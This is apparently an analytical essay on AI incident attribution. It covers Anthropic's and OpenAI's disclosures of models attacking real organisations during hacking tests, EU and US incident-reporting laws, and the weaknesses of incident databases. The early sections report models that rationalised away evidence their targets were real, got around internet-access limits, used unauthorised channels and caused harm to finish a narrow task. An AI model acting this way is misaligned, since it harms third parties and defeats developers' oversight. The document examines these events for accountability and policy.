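OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. By 9 September it had disclosed four incidents in which its models had entered real organisations' systems during hacking tests. An outside partner had built all four tests. Anthropic told Claude in the instructions that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had given it access.

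Suppose a trainer tells a locksmith's apprentice that every door on a training ground is a prop, but somebody has left the gate to the street open. The apprentice goes out and picks the lock of a real house. So far, the trainer deserves most of the blame. But if the apprentice finds a family eating dinner inside, decides they must be actors and carries on, something is wrong with the apprentice too.

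In its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around the model. Anthropic also said that Claude had believed its targets were part of the exercise.

A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed the company's security practices and two faults in the models. On 9 September Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed." It now thought the models had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real, and had been willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task.

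Experiments supported the change. Anthropic restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points in the original run after editing what it could see. Clearer signs that its surroundings were real did not meaningfully change the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Early in the original run, Mythos 5 had noted that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated.

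The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, partly because it had the same name as the fictional target. The model attacked much less often when Anthropic added signs that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped when it realised its target was real, but it carried on in most of Anthropic's reruns. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

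Anthropic trained and sells the models it analyzed here, which is a reason for caution. But the September account is less flattering to Claude than the July one, which makes it more credible. The company has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

### "Rogue AI" or "human failure"?

TechSpot wrote that Anthropic's models "went rogue and hacked three organizations." The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* took nearly the opposite view. It said that "the environment lied to the model by accident, and the model believed it," and blamed "the evaluation supply chain" because the same partner had built all four tests.

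| Incident | What people got wrong | What the models did wrong |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | Ran a hacking test without their monitoring tools and missed early warnings | Got around the limits on internet access and attacked a company outside their task |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Left internet access open, told the models it was closed, and set no limits on where they could search | Explained away signs that targets were real, or attacked without checking for permission |

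"Rogue" suggests too much independence in the Anthropic cases. The company found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they were doing. The word fits OpenAI's agents somewhat better, because some of them knowingly went outside their task and worked together through unauthorised channels.

The Next Web's explanation doesn't fit Opus 4.7, which knew it was attacking a real company. An accidental connection also can't explain what happened in a separate test by the British government's AI Security Institute. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and the model took actions beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The access can't fully explain those nine runs, because the other 34 had it too.

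The test set-up and the models' conduct were probably both necessary causes of Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. They also would not have happened if the models had stopped to check whether their targets were real.

The two explanations lead to different fixes. Closing the internet connection would have prevented these incidents, but it wouldn't stop a model from behaving recklessly when it has legitimate access. Better training reduces that recklessness, but not enough to rely on. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic's newer models took seriously harmful actions in roughly 30 per cent of runs, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5.

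People are morally and legally responsible even for the models' misconduct. The companies trained the models, chose to test them with fewer safeguards and decided how closely to monitor them. Saying that a model behaved badly helps diagnose what went wrong, but it doesn't excuse the company that made it.

### Could the victims sue?

A company that one of these models attacked could sue the developer for negligence. It would need to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, breached that duty, and so caused a foreseeable kind of loss. In a misuse case, the developer might argue that the attacker's choice broke the chain of causation, but it would not have that defence here because no attacker made such a choice.

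Courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether the exact route to it was, so the warning in May would help the victim even if OpenAI argued that nobody knew about the flaw its models used. In Anthropic's case, neither the company nor its testing partner knew that the internet connection was open, so a court would have to ask who should have checked. Anthropic itself wrote that checking every connection beforehand, or watching the tests as they ran, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

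Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a good attitude for an engineering team, because staff who fear punishment may hide mistakes. But the statement is not an offer of compensation, and "as if" leaves open how much of the fault Anthropic thinks was its partner's.

Klonick sees "no clear liability" in the Hugging Face case and wants rules that cover harm to third parties. Ordinary negligence law probably gives victims more recourse than she implies, but a lawsuit would be slow and its result uncertain. European regulators have reportedly asked both companies about their tests, which may produce answers sooner. Victims may also prefer not to sue. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, thanked OpenAI's team and called it "quite mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously!"

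### Who responds after an AI harm

Hugging Face got a detailed public explanation, which is unusual. Richards and colleagues examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 4,743 related reports, as of March 2025. The database's editors had been trying since 2023 to label official responses from the organisations that built or ran the AI. They had labelled 163 reports, covering 48 incidents, but only five of these were official responses that a company had volunteered.

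One of the five came from Microsoft, whose chatbot Tay had posted racist messages within a day of its launch. Another came from the maker of a security robot that had collided with a toddler in a shopping centre. The companies could hardly have denied what had happened. They promised to learn from their mistakes but did not explain what they had learned or would do differently.

The other labelled reports contained either statements that journalists and regulators had asked for, or reactions from other people, such as victims, parents and politicians. Incidents with no known culprit were more likely to have these reports, as the table shows.

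| Who built and ran the AI | Share of all incidents | Share of incidents with a labelled response |
|---|---|---|
| The same known organisation | 45% | 33% |
| Nobody knows | 9.4% | 29% |

Richards and colleagues conclude that being able to identify a responsible party does not make accountability more likely. The figures are weaker evidence for this than they look. A company that nobody can identify cannot issue an official response, so the second row mainly reflects public outcry, which isn't the same as holding somebody to account. The percentages also represent only about 16 and 14 incidents.

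About 80 per cent of the incidents with no known culprit involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI. After fake nude pictures of pupils circulated at a high school in New Jersey, parents organised, police investigated and politicians proposed new laws, aimed almost entirely at people who make or share such pictures. Richards and colleagues point out that the debate over deepfakes largely overlooked the social media companies that let people post them anonymously. This supports the worry that focusing on a human culprit can leave a company with too little of the blame.

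A company's response also seems to depend on who the victim is. When Tay insulted ordinary users, Microsoft published a blog post, but when one of its AI products harmed an organisation, it began a formal inquiry within a month. This is only one comparison, and the incidents differed in other ways. OpenAI's response to Hugging Face fits the pattern, since OpenAI hired outside security experts and let METR investigate. Where another business had built its product on a big technology company's language model, Richards and colleagues found no response from the big company.

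## How laws define the link between AI and an incident

AI companies have mostly been free to decide whether to explain a harm that involved their products. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York are now making them report some of these incidents to the authorities. These rules have to define how closely an AI system must be connected to a harm, and their wording differs noticeably.

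### The European Union

The EU AI Act defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 73 of the Act requires the system's provider, normally the company that developed it, to report the incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The provider has at most 15 days to report after becoming aware of the incident, ten if somebody died, and two if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure.

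In draft guidance, the European Commission considers an indirect link enough, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. One example is an AI system that gives a wrong medical analysis, where the harm would normally come through a doctor who trusted it. Calling the link indirect means that there are steps between the system and the harm, but it doesn't settle whether the harm would have happened without the AI.

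Article 73 covers only "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, and in practice it does not bind anyone yet. Many web pages still say it applies from 2 August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus entered into force a week before that date, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, now says incident reporting will start on 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the amendments postponed a different chapter, which determines which systems are high-risk. A lawyer could therefore argue that Article 73 already applies, but there are no high-risk systems for it to apply to until that chapter takes effect.

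Since August 2025, companies behind the most advanced general-purpose models, the kind that run chatbots and agents, have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes this duty in more detail. Signing the code is voluntary, but regulators assume that a company that follows it complies with the Act, according to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University.

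act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets out what the code requires. A company has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other harms. It must describe the chain of events and its evidence of the model's involvement. Later it must analyse the root cause, including what users typed and how anybody got around the safeguards. That last item suggests that the code covers misuse as well as malfunctions.

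The companies must also watch for incidents in news reports and incident databases, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). An exaggerated headline could therefore start an official process. This is less of a worry because the company, unlike most readers, can check the headline against its own logs.

### California and New York

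California's SB 53 (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to *frontier developers*, companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They must report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

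Most misuse would have to qualify as harm from a "catastrophic risk". This means that the developer's work on a model, or its release of the model, must "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
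- committed a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evaded the control of its developer or user

A company must also report some smaller events. These include a loss of control over a model that causes any death or bodily injury, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring.

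New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses nearly the same definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that aligned it with California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The main difference is the reporting deadline, which Section 1422 sets at 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

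| | AI Act, Article 73 | EU code of practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | The AI system's | The model's, whoever was using it | The developer's and the model's | Same as SB 53 |
| How close the link must be | Direct or indirect, and at least reasonably likely | Direct or indirect; reasonable suspicion can be enough | "Materially contribute", for catastrophic harm | Same as SB 53 |
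| Harm needed | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Over 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion of damage; less in a few special cases | Same as SB 53 |
| Deadline | 2, 10 or 15 days | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
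| Who reports | Provider of a high-risk system, to national authorities | Provider of an advanced general-purpose model, to the AI Office | Frontier developer, to the Office of Emergency Services | Frontier developer, to the Department of Financial Services |
| Starting date | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

### What counts as a material contribution

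SB 53 does not define "materially". The word seems to mean that the model's contribution to the harm must reach some minimum size. The model doesn't have to be a but-for cause, so a developer couldn't escape the definition by showing that a rival's model would have given the same help.

Courts elsewhere have set a low minimum for a material contribution. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a steelworker breathed in harmful dust from two sources at work, only one of which was his employer's fault. The House of Lords held that any contribution more than negligible was material. Californian judges don't have to follow that decision, but if they did, a model that wrote one useful script for a billion-dollar attack might count as having made a material contribution.

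SB 53 comes closest to a counterfactual test in one of its exclusions. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out risk from information a model provides if the public can get that information "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model such as the one behind a chatbot). This compares what the model provided with what the user could have found without one. Because other foundation models do not count as sources, the exclusion does not apply just because two chatbots give the same dangerous answer.

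However, the exclusion depends on whether the information was available, which is a poor measure of how much the AI helped. The words "substantially similar form" may reduce this problem. The information in the attack plans that GAO's investigators got from chatbots "wasn't new", but facts scattered over a hundred web pages are arguably not similar in form to a finished plan.

The exclusion also covers only information. An agent that breaks into a network does more than inform its user, so a developer probably couldn't rely on the exclusion just because the agent's techniques were old and well known, as JadePuffer's were.

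An earlier draft from the New York State Senate came closer to a test of uplift. It would have attributed a harm by an "intervening human actor" to the developer only if the developer's activities made it "substantially easier or more likely" for that person to inflict it. A court would have had to decide whether two percentage points were a substantial increase for the 100 swindlers whose success rate AI raised from 10 to 12 per cent.

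The final Act has no such test, which is probably right for a reporting law, because no company could estimate uplift in 72 hours. The Act does let a large developer argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for the harm. That argument might help in a lawsuit, but it does not excuse a failure to report. The state can seek up to $1 million for a first failure and up to $3 million for each later one.

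### A theft from a hospital

Suppose a man wants to sell patient records. He gives an AI agent the name of a hospital in Lyon and a stolen password, tells it to copy everything, and leaves it running overnight. The agent runs on a frontier model that an American company offers in Europe, California and New York. The agent copies the records of 200,000 patients. The hospital keeps working, nobody is injured, and the clean-up costs $30 million.

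Article 73 probably wouldn't cover this theft even after December 2027, because a general-purpose agent is unlikely to count as a high-risk system. Under the code of practice, though, the company would have to report the theft within five days if it is a serious cybersecurity breach. Otherwise the company would have 15 days, because stealing medical records probably breaches patients' data protection rights. The thief's choice of the hospital doesn't affect the duty to report, but the company would include it in the report as part of the chain of events.

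If the agent had also corrupted the records, the deadline could fall to two days. The Commission's draft guidance treats the loss or corruption of patient data as irreversible disruption, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). That guidance is for high-risk systems, but Latham & Watkins thinks companies can use it as a reference point for general-purpose models too.

Under SB 53, the company would have nothing to report. Property includes intangible property, so the records might count, but each would have to be worth about $5,000 for the damage to reach the $1 billion threshold. A fall in a company's share price would not count toward that threshold, as a California State Assembly analysis of the law notes. The outcome will be the same in New York from January 2027.

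Now suppose the damage comes to $2 billion. Under California's law, whether the company must report the cyberattack then depends on whether the thief supervised it. If he slept while it ran, nobody supervised it and the company must report it. If he stayed up and approved every command, the company probably doesn't have to, although the hospital has lost just as much.

The company might argue that even the sleeping thief intervened, because he chose the hospital and supplied the password. The words more naturally refer to supervision of the break-in while it happens, since otherwise the law would not cover almost any attack that a criminal starts, but the wording allows the company's argument. Journalists confused "no human at the keyboard" with "no human directing it" in the JadePuffer case, and whether a company has broken the law could depend on the same distinction.

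Finally, suppose the agent shuts down the hospital's computers and one patient dies. If the thief asked only for the records, the company may have lost control of its model, and one death is enough to require a report. If the thief ordered the shutdown, the model did what its user wanted, and one death is far below the threshold of 50 deaths.

| What happened | EU code of practice | SB 53 and RAISE |
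|---|---|---|
| The agent steals records overnight, with $30 million of damage | Report | No report |
| The same, with $2 billion of damage | Report | Report, on the more natural reading |
| The same, but the thief approves every step | Report | Probably no report |
| The agent exceeds its instructions and one patient dies | Report | Report, if this is a "loss of control" |
| The thief orders the shutdown and one patient dies | Report | Probably no report |

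The results differ because the laws have different purposes. The EU wants reports of many kinds of serious harm and uses them to learn what part a human played. California's legislators wanted warning of extreme failures by the most powerful models, and they used the absence of human supervision to help identify them. This keeps ordinary crime out of the reporting system, but a company has to determine who was in charge before it knows whether to report.

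SB 53, California's AI safety law, did not cover the break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, the kind of event that had worried the law's supporters. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The models had escaped OpenAI's control, but nobody died or was hurt, and there is no sign that the damage approached $1 billion. The early New York draft would probably have covered the break-in, because it required reports of a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if the event gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

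### How officials described real attacks

Congress relied on Anthropic's own account when it reacted to the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025. The House Homeland Security Committee asked Dario Amodei to testify. Its chairman, Andrew Garbarino, said a foreign adversary had used a commercial AI system to carry out nearly an entire operation with minimal human involvement.

Garbarino's wording made clear that the adversary, not Claude, had decided to spy. But "nearly an entire operation" omits the restriction to tactical work, as Anthropic's own blog post had, and human involvement was minimal only when measured by the number of steps. Calling Amodei to testify was still sensible, because only Anthropic had the attackers' conversations with Claude.

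European officials had a harder case to describe because no hacker was involved. On 9 October 2026, the Commission convened its AI scientific panel to discuss "incidents of loss of control of models". Five days later, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests for information. "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control," she said, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies involved and described "rogue models escaping the testing environment".

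Those descriptions fit OpenAI's agents better than Anthropic's models, which had an open connection. This distinction was gone by December, when Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that agents at both companies "broke out of testing environments".

The Commission's questions were more useful than its slogan. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, they covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Virkkunen also mentioned external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. Companies control all of these, so the questions would be worth asking whether the models had gone rogue or made careless mistakes.

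Some coverage also made the procedure sound further along than it was. Constantin's article appeared under the headline "EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks". Seven weeks later, a Commission spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Asking questions is investigating in the everyday sense, but a formal investigation can end in a fine of up to 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January.

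It is unclear whether the Commission would win. The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers doubt that it covers models still in testing. But people familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The code of practice, which both companies signed, helps the Commission a little because its duties cover a model's whole life, including before release, according to act legal. However, a voluntary code can't extend the law. The case would depend on what the companies did, so the Commission wouldn't need to prove that the models were "rogue".

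### Reporting before the cause is clear

If companies wait for proof of what caused an incident, the evidence may be gone. According to act legal's summary, the Commission reasons that the relevant information is often "dispersed, ephemeral, and easily lost". Article 73 also requires a provider to tell the authorities before altering the system in ways that could spoil a later study of the causes. An attack may also still be going on, and a hospital that hears on the fifth day that an agent is using stolen passwords can change its own passwords.

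The drawback of early reporting is that early accounts are often wrong. Anthropic first blamed the break-ins by its models mainly on how the tests were set up, and a month later it added that the models themselves were at fault. A report due within 15 days of the first account would have contained only the first explanation.

A wrong first report does little harm if somebody corrects it. The European code requires updates every four weeks and a final report, with a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident. California and New York let a developer amend its report but don't require it to, so officials there might have only the first version. The New York governor's memorandum on signing the RAISE Act did allow reports about models that outsiders have modified to describe the limits of the developer's knowledge, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE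 Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

Reports under both state laws are also exempt from public records requests, so a hasty guess about the cause won't become a headline the next day. But outside researchers can't correct the guess. The public will get only anonymised, combined information, in yearly reports that start in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

Mistakes in legislation last longer. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and it took eight months to become law, even though its most important change was to postpone some dates. New York amended the RAISE Act in about three months, but the law had not yet taken effect, and the governor and legislature already agreed.

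Authorities should therefore accept reports even when the evidence of a causal link is weak, but want much stronger evidence before they write rules that depend on that link. Some rules don't depend on it. Nobody disputes that OpenAI's models broke into another company and that SB 53 did not require a report, so California can close that gap without deciding how much the models were at fault. The case for the AI Kill Switch Act depends much more on the details of the incident, because a switch would have helped at Hugging Face only if somebody had known to use it.

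## How incident databases count, and what a report should record

The incident reports that companies file under the California and New York laws are confidential, so anyone who wants to know how often AI plays a part in attacks has to use a public database. Two of the largest draw their cases mainly from the news, so they have the same weaknesses as news coverage.

### From a news story to a database entry

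The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses language models to classify and summarise news about AI incidents and hazards. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor has worked since November 2024. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into an "event". Language models sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. They then label each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. Another model writes the entry's title and summary from three articles, favouring highly ranked outlets. The OECD warns that it does not independently verify what the articles say.

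Under the OECD's definition, an AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm can be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. If the AI "could plausibly lead to" such harm but hasn't, the event is an *AI hazard*. For example, a swindler's use of a chatbot to write a false invoice is an incident if a bakery pays the invoice, but a hazard if the police arrest him before he sends it.

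The definition sets no minimum level of harm and doesn't exclude harm that would have happened without AI. A fraud in which AI only corrected the spelling could arguably count. A large number of incidents is therefore not evidence that AI made a large difference.

Anyone can submit an article to the AI Incident Database through a web form, and human editors decide whether it describes a new incident, adds to an old one or doesn't belong. Their definition of an incident covers an "alleged harm or near harm event", so nobody has to prove the harm first. Risks that have not yet led to such an event go into a separate category called issues (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*).

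Human editing keeps the AI Incident Database small. Its entry on JadePuffer, from July, is number 1578, while the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 19,565 incidents and hazards by early December 2026.

### How a role becomes "pivotal"

The OECD monitor's entry on the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 is titled *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks*. Each press article in the entry is followed by a paragraph, generated by a language model, justifying the article's label. At least seven of these paragraphs describe the AI's role or actions as "pivotal".

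The OECD's definition doesn't include the word "pivotal", and the entry doesn't explain what would make a role pivotal. If it means that the attacks would have failed without Claude, nobody had tested that. The model had only the articles to go on, and the articles relied on Anthropic's report, so all seven paragraphs repeat one company's account.

The monitor also uses "pivotal" where it makes little sense. On 2 December 2026 it logged Anthropic's use of pirated books to train Claude and described the AI system's role as "pivotal in causing this harm". But people had to copy the books before any model could learn from them. "Pivotal" seems to be stock wording for an event that meets the definition, so researchers shouldn't treat it as a finding.

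Some of the paragraphs on the espionage campaign contain clear mistakes. According to one, the hackers infiltrated about 30 organisations, but that was the number they targeted. According to another, Claude's hallucinations "played a direct role in enabling these attacks", although Anthropic had described Claude's invented data as an obstacle for the attackers. The software also filed three articles about Claude's political bias in the same entry, presumably because Anthropic published its work on both subjects on the same day.

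Other paragraphs in the entry mention that some experts were sceptical or that the attacks were not fully autonomous. The summary at the top, which is the part most people will read, leaves out these caveats.

### Two records of JadePuffer

The monitor's first entry on JadePuffer calls it the "First Fully Autonomous AI-Driven Ransomware Attack". According to the OECD summary, the AI encrypted or deleted records "without human intervention". That is a fair description of the execution, but the summary mentions no attacker other than the AI, so readers will probably conclude that nobody directed the attack.

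The monitor's design makes such an entry hard to correct. According to the OECD, the software writes the summary when it adds an event and collects further articles for only four days. Clark explained the human's role five days after publishing Sysdig's report. In early August the summary still had its original wording.

*Incident 1578* in the AI Incident Database, written by a human editor, has a better title, "LLM-Driven Ransomware Operator Dubbed JADEPUFFER Reportedly Targeted Production Database". The title presents JadePuffer as an operator who used a model, and "reportedly" shows that the claim came from someone else. The description names Sysdig as the source.

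The rest of the entry is less careful. It lists "agentic threat actors" next to "cybercriminals" among those who deployed the AI, which could suggest that an agent deployed itself. It also lists ordinary database software among the AI systems involved. All four attached reports are Sysdig's own account or retellings of it, and they don't include CyberScoop's interview with Clark.

### Why the totals mislead

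Entries can represent very different amounts of harm. The OECD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks Target Autonomous AI Agents and Enterprises* treats a security firm's whole annual threat report as a single incident. The OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Escalate, Lowering Barriers for Hackers* (2026) does the same with an Anthropic study of 832 banned accounts. That study also discusses the 2025 espionage campaign, which already had its own entry, so adding up the entries counts some attacks twice.

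Repeated coverage can also create new entries. The OECD acknowledges that articles published after the four days are likely to become a separate event. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to settle the dispute over pirated books, but the monitor dated its entry to December 2026, apparently because of a new article that mentioned a Croatian novelist. A second entry is sometimes justified. The monitor has two for JadePuffer, and *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the July follow-up as a campaign with new software.

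Counting hazards inflates the total further. Of the nine entries dated 2 December at the top of the monitor's list, five were warnings. In one, Elon Musk said that AI could lead to human extinction, and in another, the Greek prime minister warned students about deepfakes. If politicians give more such warnings next year, the total will rise even if AI does no more harm.

A total also needs a denominator, a number to compare it with. Suppose a country has 10,000 frauds a year, and a database records 100 in which the swindler used AI in the first year and 200 in the second. Meanwhile, the number of people using AI grows from 10 million to 40 million, and the number of news stories about AI grows from 2,000 to 8,000.

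| Measure | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted frauds recorded | 100 | 200 | Doubled |
| Share of all frauds | 1% | 2% | Doubled |
| Frauds per million AI users | 10 | 5 | Halved |
| Share of AI news stories | 5% | 2.5% | Halved |

A journalist could use these figures to write that AI fraud was soaring or that AI was getting safer. The country had 10,000 frauds in both years, so some fraudsters may simply have changed their tools.

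The monitor's front page uses the last of these measures. According to the page, incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The share could have fallen because AI became safer, or because other AI news increased, such as stories about AI companies' share prices. The OECD's working paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* has a similar limitation, since it tracks the share of coverage that each of 14 themes receives. More deepfake stories would reduce the share for cyberattacks even if the number of cyberattacks stayed the same.

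The news sources also affect the total. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined English-language coverage from 27 countries and found that the risks emphasised varied with the country and the outlet's politics. A database that depends on news will have the same slant.

### What editors do about uncertainty

*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) explains that the AI Incident Database left incidents untitled because descriptions change as people learn more and participants would have struggled to agree on titles. Incidents now have titles, but the database tells its editors to use "reportedly", "allegedly" or "purportedly" where appropriate. Editors must also reuse the existing incident number when a new article covers an event already in the database.

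*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) introduced the *variant* for harms that recur in nearly the same way. A variant has the same causes, harms and AI system as an incident already in the database, and editors can attach it to that incident without writing a new entry.

Paeth and colleagues also describe an add-on classification that marks each technical detail as "known" or "potential" and keeps the text that supports it. Later editors can upgrade or downgrade a detail when evidence arrives. This is a good system, but by 2024 editors had applied it to only 188 of more than 750 incidents.

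Paeth and colleagues accept that nobody may ever know whether a harm would have happened without the AI. They argue that database editors should record incidents anyway, as investigators in aviation and cybersecurity do under similar doubt. That seems right, provided that editors state the doubt in the entry.

### What an AI company can count

An AI company can learn of an attack without relying on news coverage. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), the Anthropic study that the OECD logged as one incident, covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers compared what each user had asked for with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and recorded 13,873 observations.

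The results include routine misuse that rarely makes the news. Of the 832 users, about 67 per cent sought help writing malicious software. Only 54, or 6.5 per cent, used Claude to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. Someone who had read only about JadePuffer and the espionage campaign might have expected that share to be much higher.

Guru and colleagues also scored each user's risk from 0 to 100 by adding points for the threat the user posed, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. The share of users with at least a medium score rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second.

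The researchers add the parts of the score instead of multiplying them, so a user can score highly without a known victim. They chose this so that the company would notice dangerous work early. The score doesn't measure uplift or damage, and the researchers warn that it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. The OECD's entry nevertheless says that AI contributed to major hacks, especially of cryptocurrency firms. That claim seems to come from press coverage, not from the study.

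The accounts also include only people who used Claude, whom Anthropic caught, and about whom it had enough detail to identify their techniques. Better detection alone could have produced the rise in risk. Suppose 400 riskier users and 600 less risky ones misuse Claude in each half of the year. In the first half, Anthropic catches 90 of the riskier users and 180 of the others, so the riskier ones make up 33 per cent of those it catches. In the second half, with better detection, it catches 230 of the riskier users and again 180 of the others. The riskier users' share rises to 56 per cent, although the attackers haven't changed.

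Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They also point out that users made fewer requests for phishing and more for exploring accounts on a victim's network. That makes a real change more likely but doesn't prove it, because a company that gets better at spotting such requests will also find more of them. Still, the study has a known total and a stated selection method, so it is better evidence of how attackers use Claude than a count of news stories.

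### Six mechanisms of harm

Counting works better when similar cases are in the same category. Hoffmann's study for CSET, the Georgetown policy centre, sorts AI harms by how they happen. She derived six mechanisms from more than 200 incidents in the AI Incident Database, then checked them against a random sample of 200.

| Mechanism | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds the system to do harm | An app for making fake nude pictures |
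| AI misuse | A user turns a system to harm against its developer's wishes | The 2025 espionage campaign |
| Attacks on AI systems | A cyberattack makes an AI system behave harmfully or fail to act | A hacker makes a bank's fraud filter ignore false invoices |
| AI failures | The system makes an error, malfunctions or is biased | A hospital program misses cases of sepsis |
| Failures of human oversight | People and a system fail as a team | The safety driver in Uber's test car looks at a phone |
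| Integration harm | A working system does harm because of where somebody uses it | A route planner sends lorries past a school at home time |

The first three mechanisms are intentional and the other three are not. The scheme's main advantage is that it shows who needs to act. Hoffmann separates misuse from harm by design because the user wants the harm in both cases, but the developer wants it only in harm by design.

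Outsiders often can't tell misuse from harm by design, because they don't know which model the attacker used. JadePuffer is probably misuse, but Sysdig never identified the model. If the operator used one built for crime, the attack would be harm by design.

The break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face is harder to classify. It involved a failure of oversight, and an editor could also call the models' conduct an AI failure, since Hoffmann accepts that several mechanisms can operate at once. But that would put an agent that chose to attack another company in the same category as a program that misread a medical chart, so the scheme would still need to be combined with a record of who chose the goal.

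### A record with separate fields

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) mentions using incident records to prevent repeat incidents, find new risks, check whether safeguards work and estimate risks for insurance. For any of these uses, a record should separate the claims that people tend to merge when they say that AI carried out an attack.

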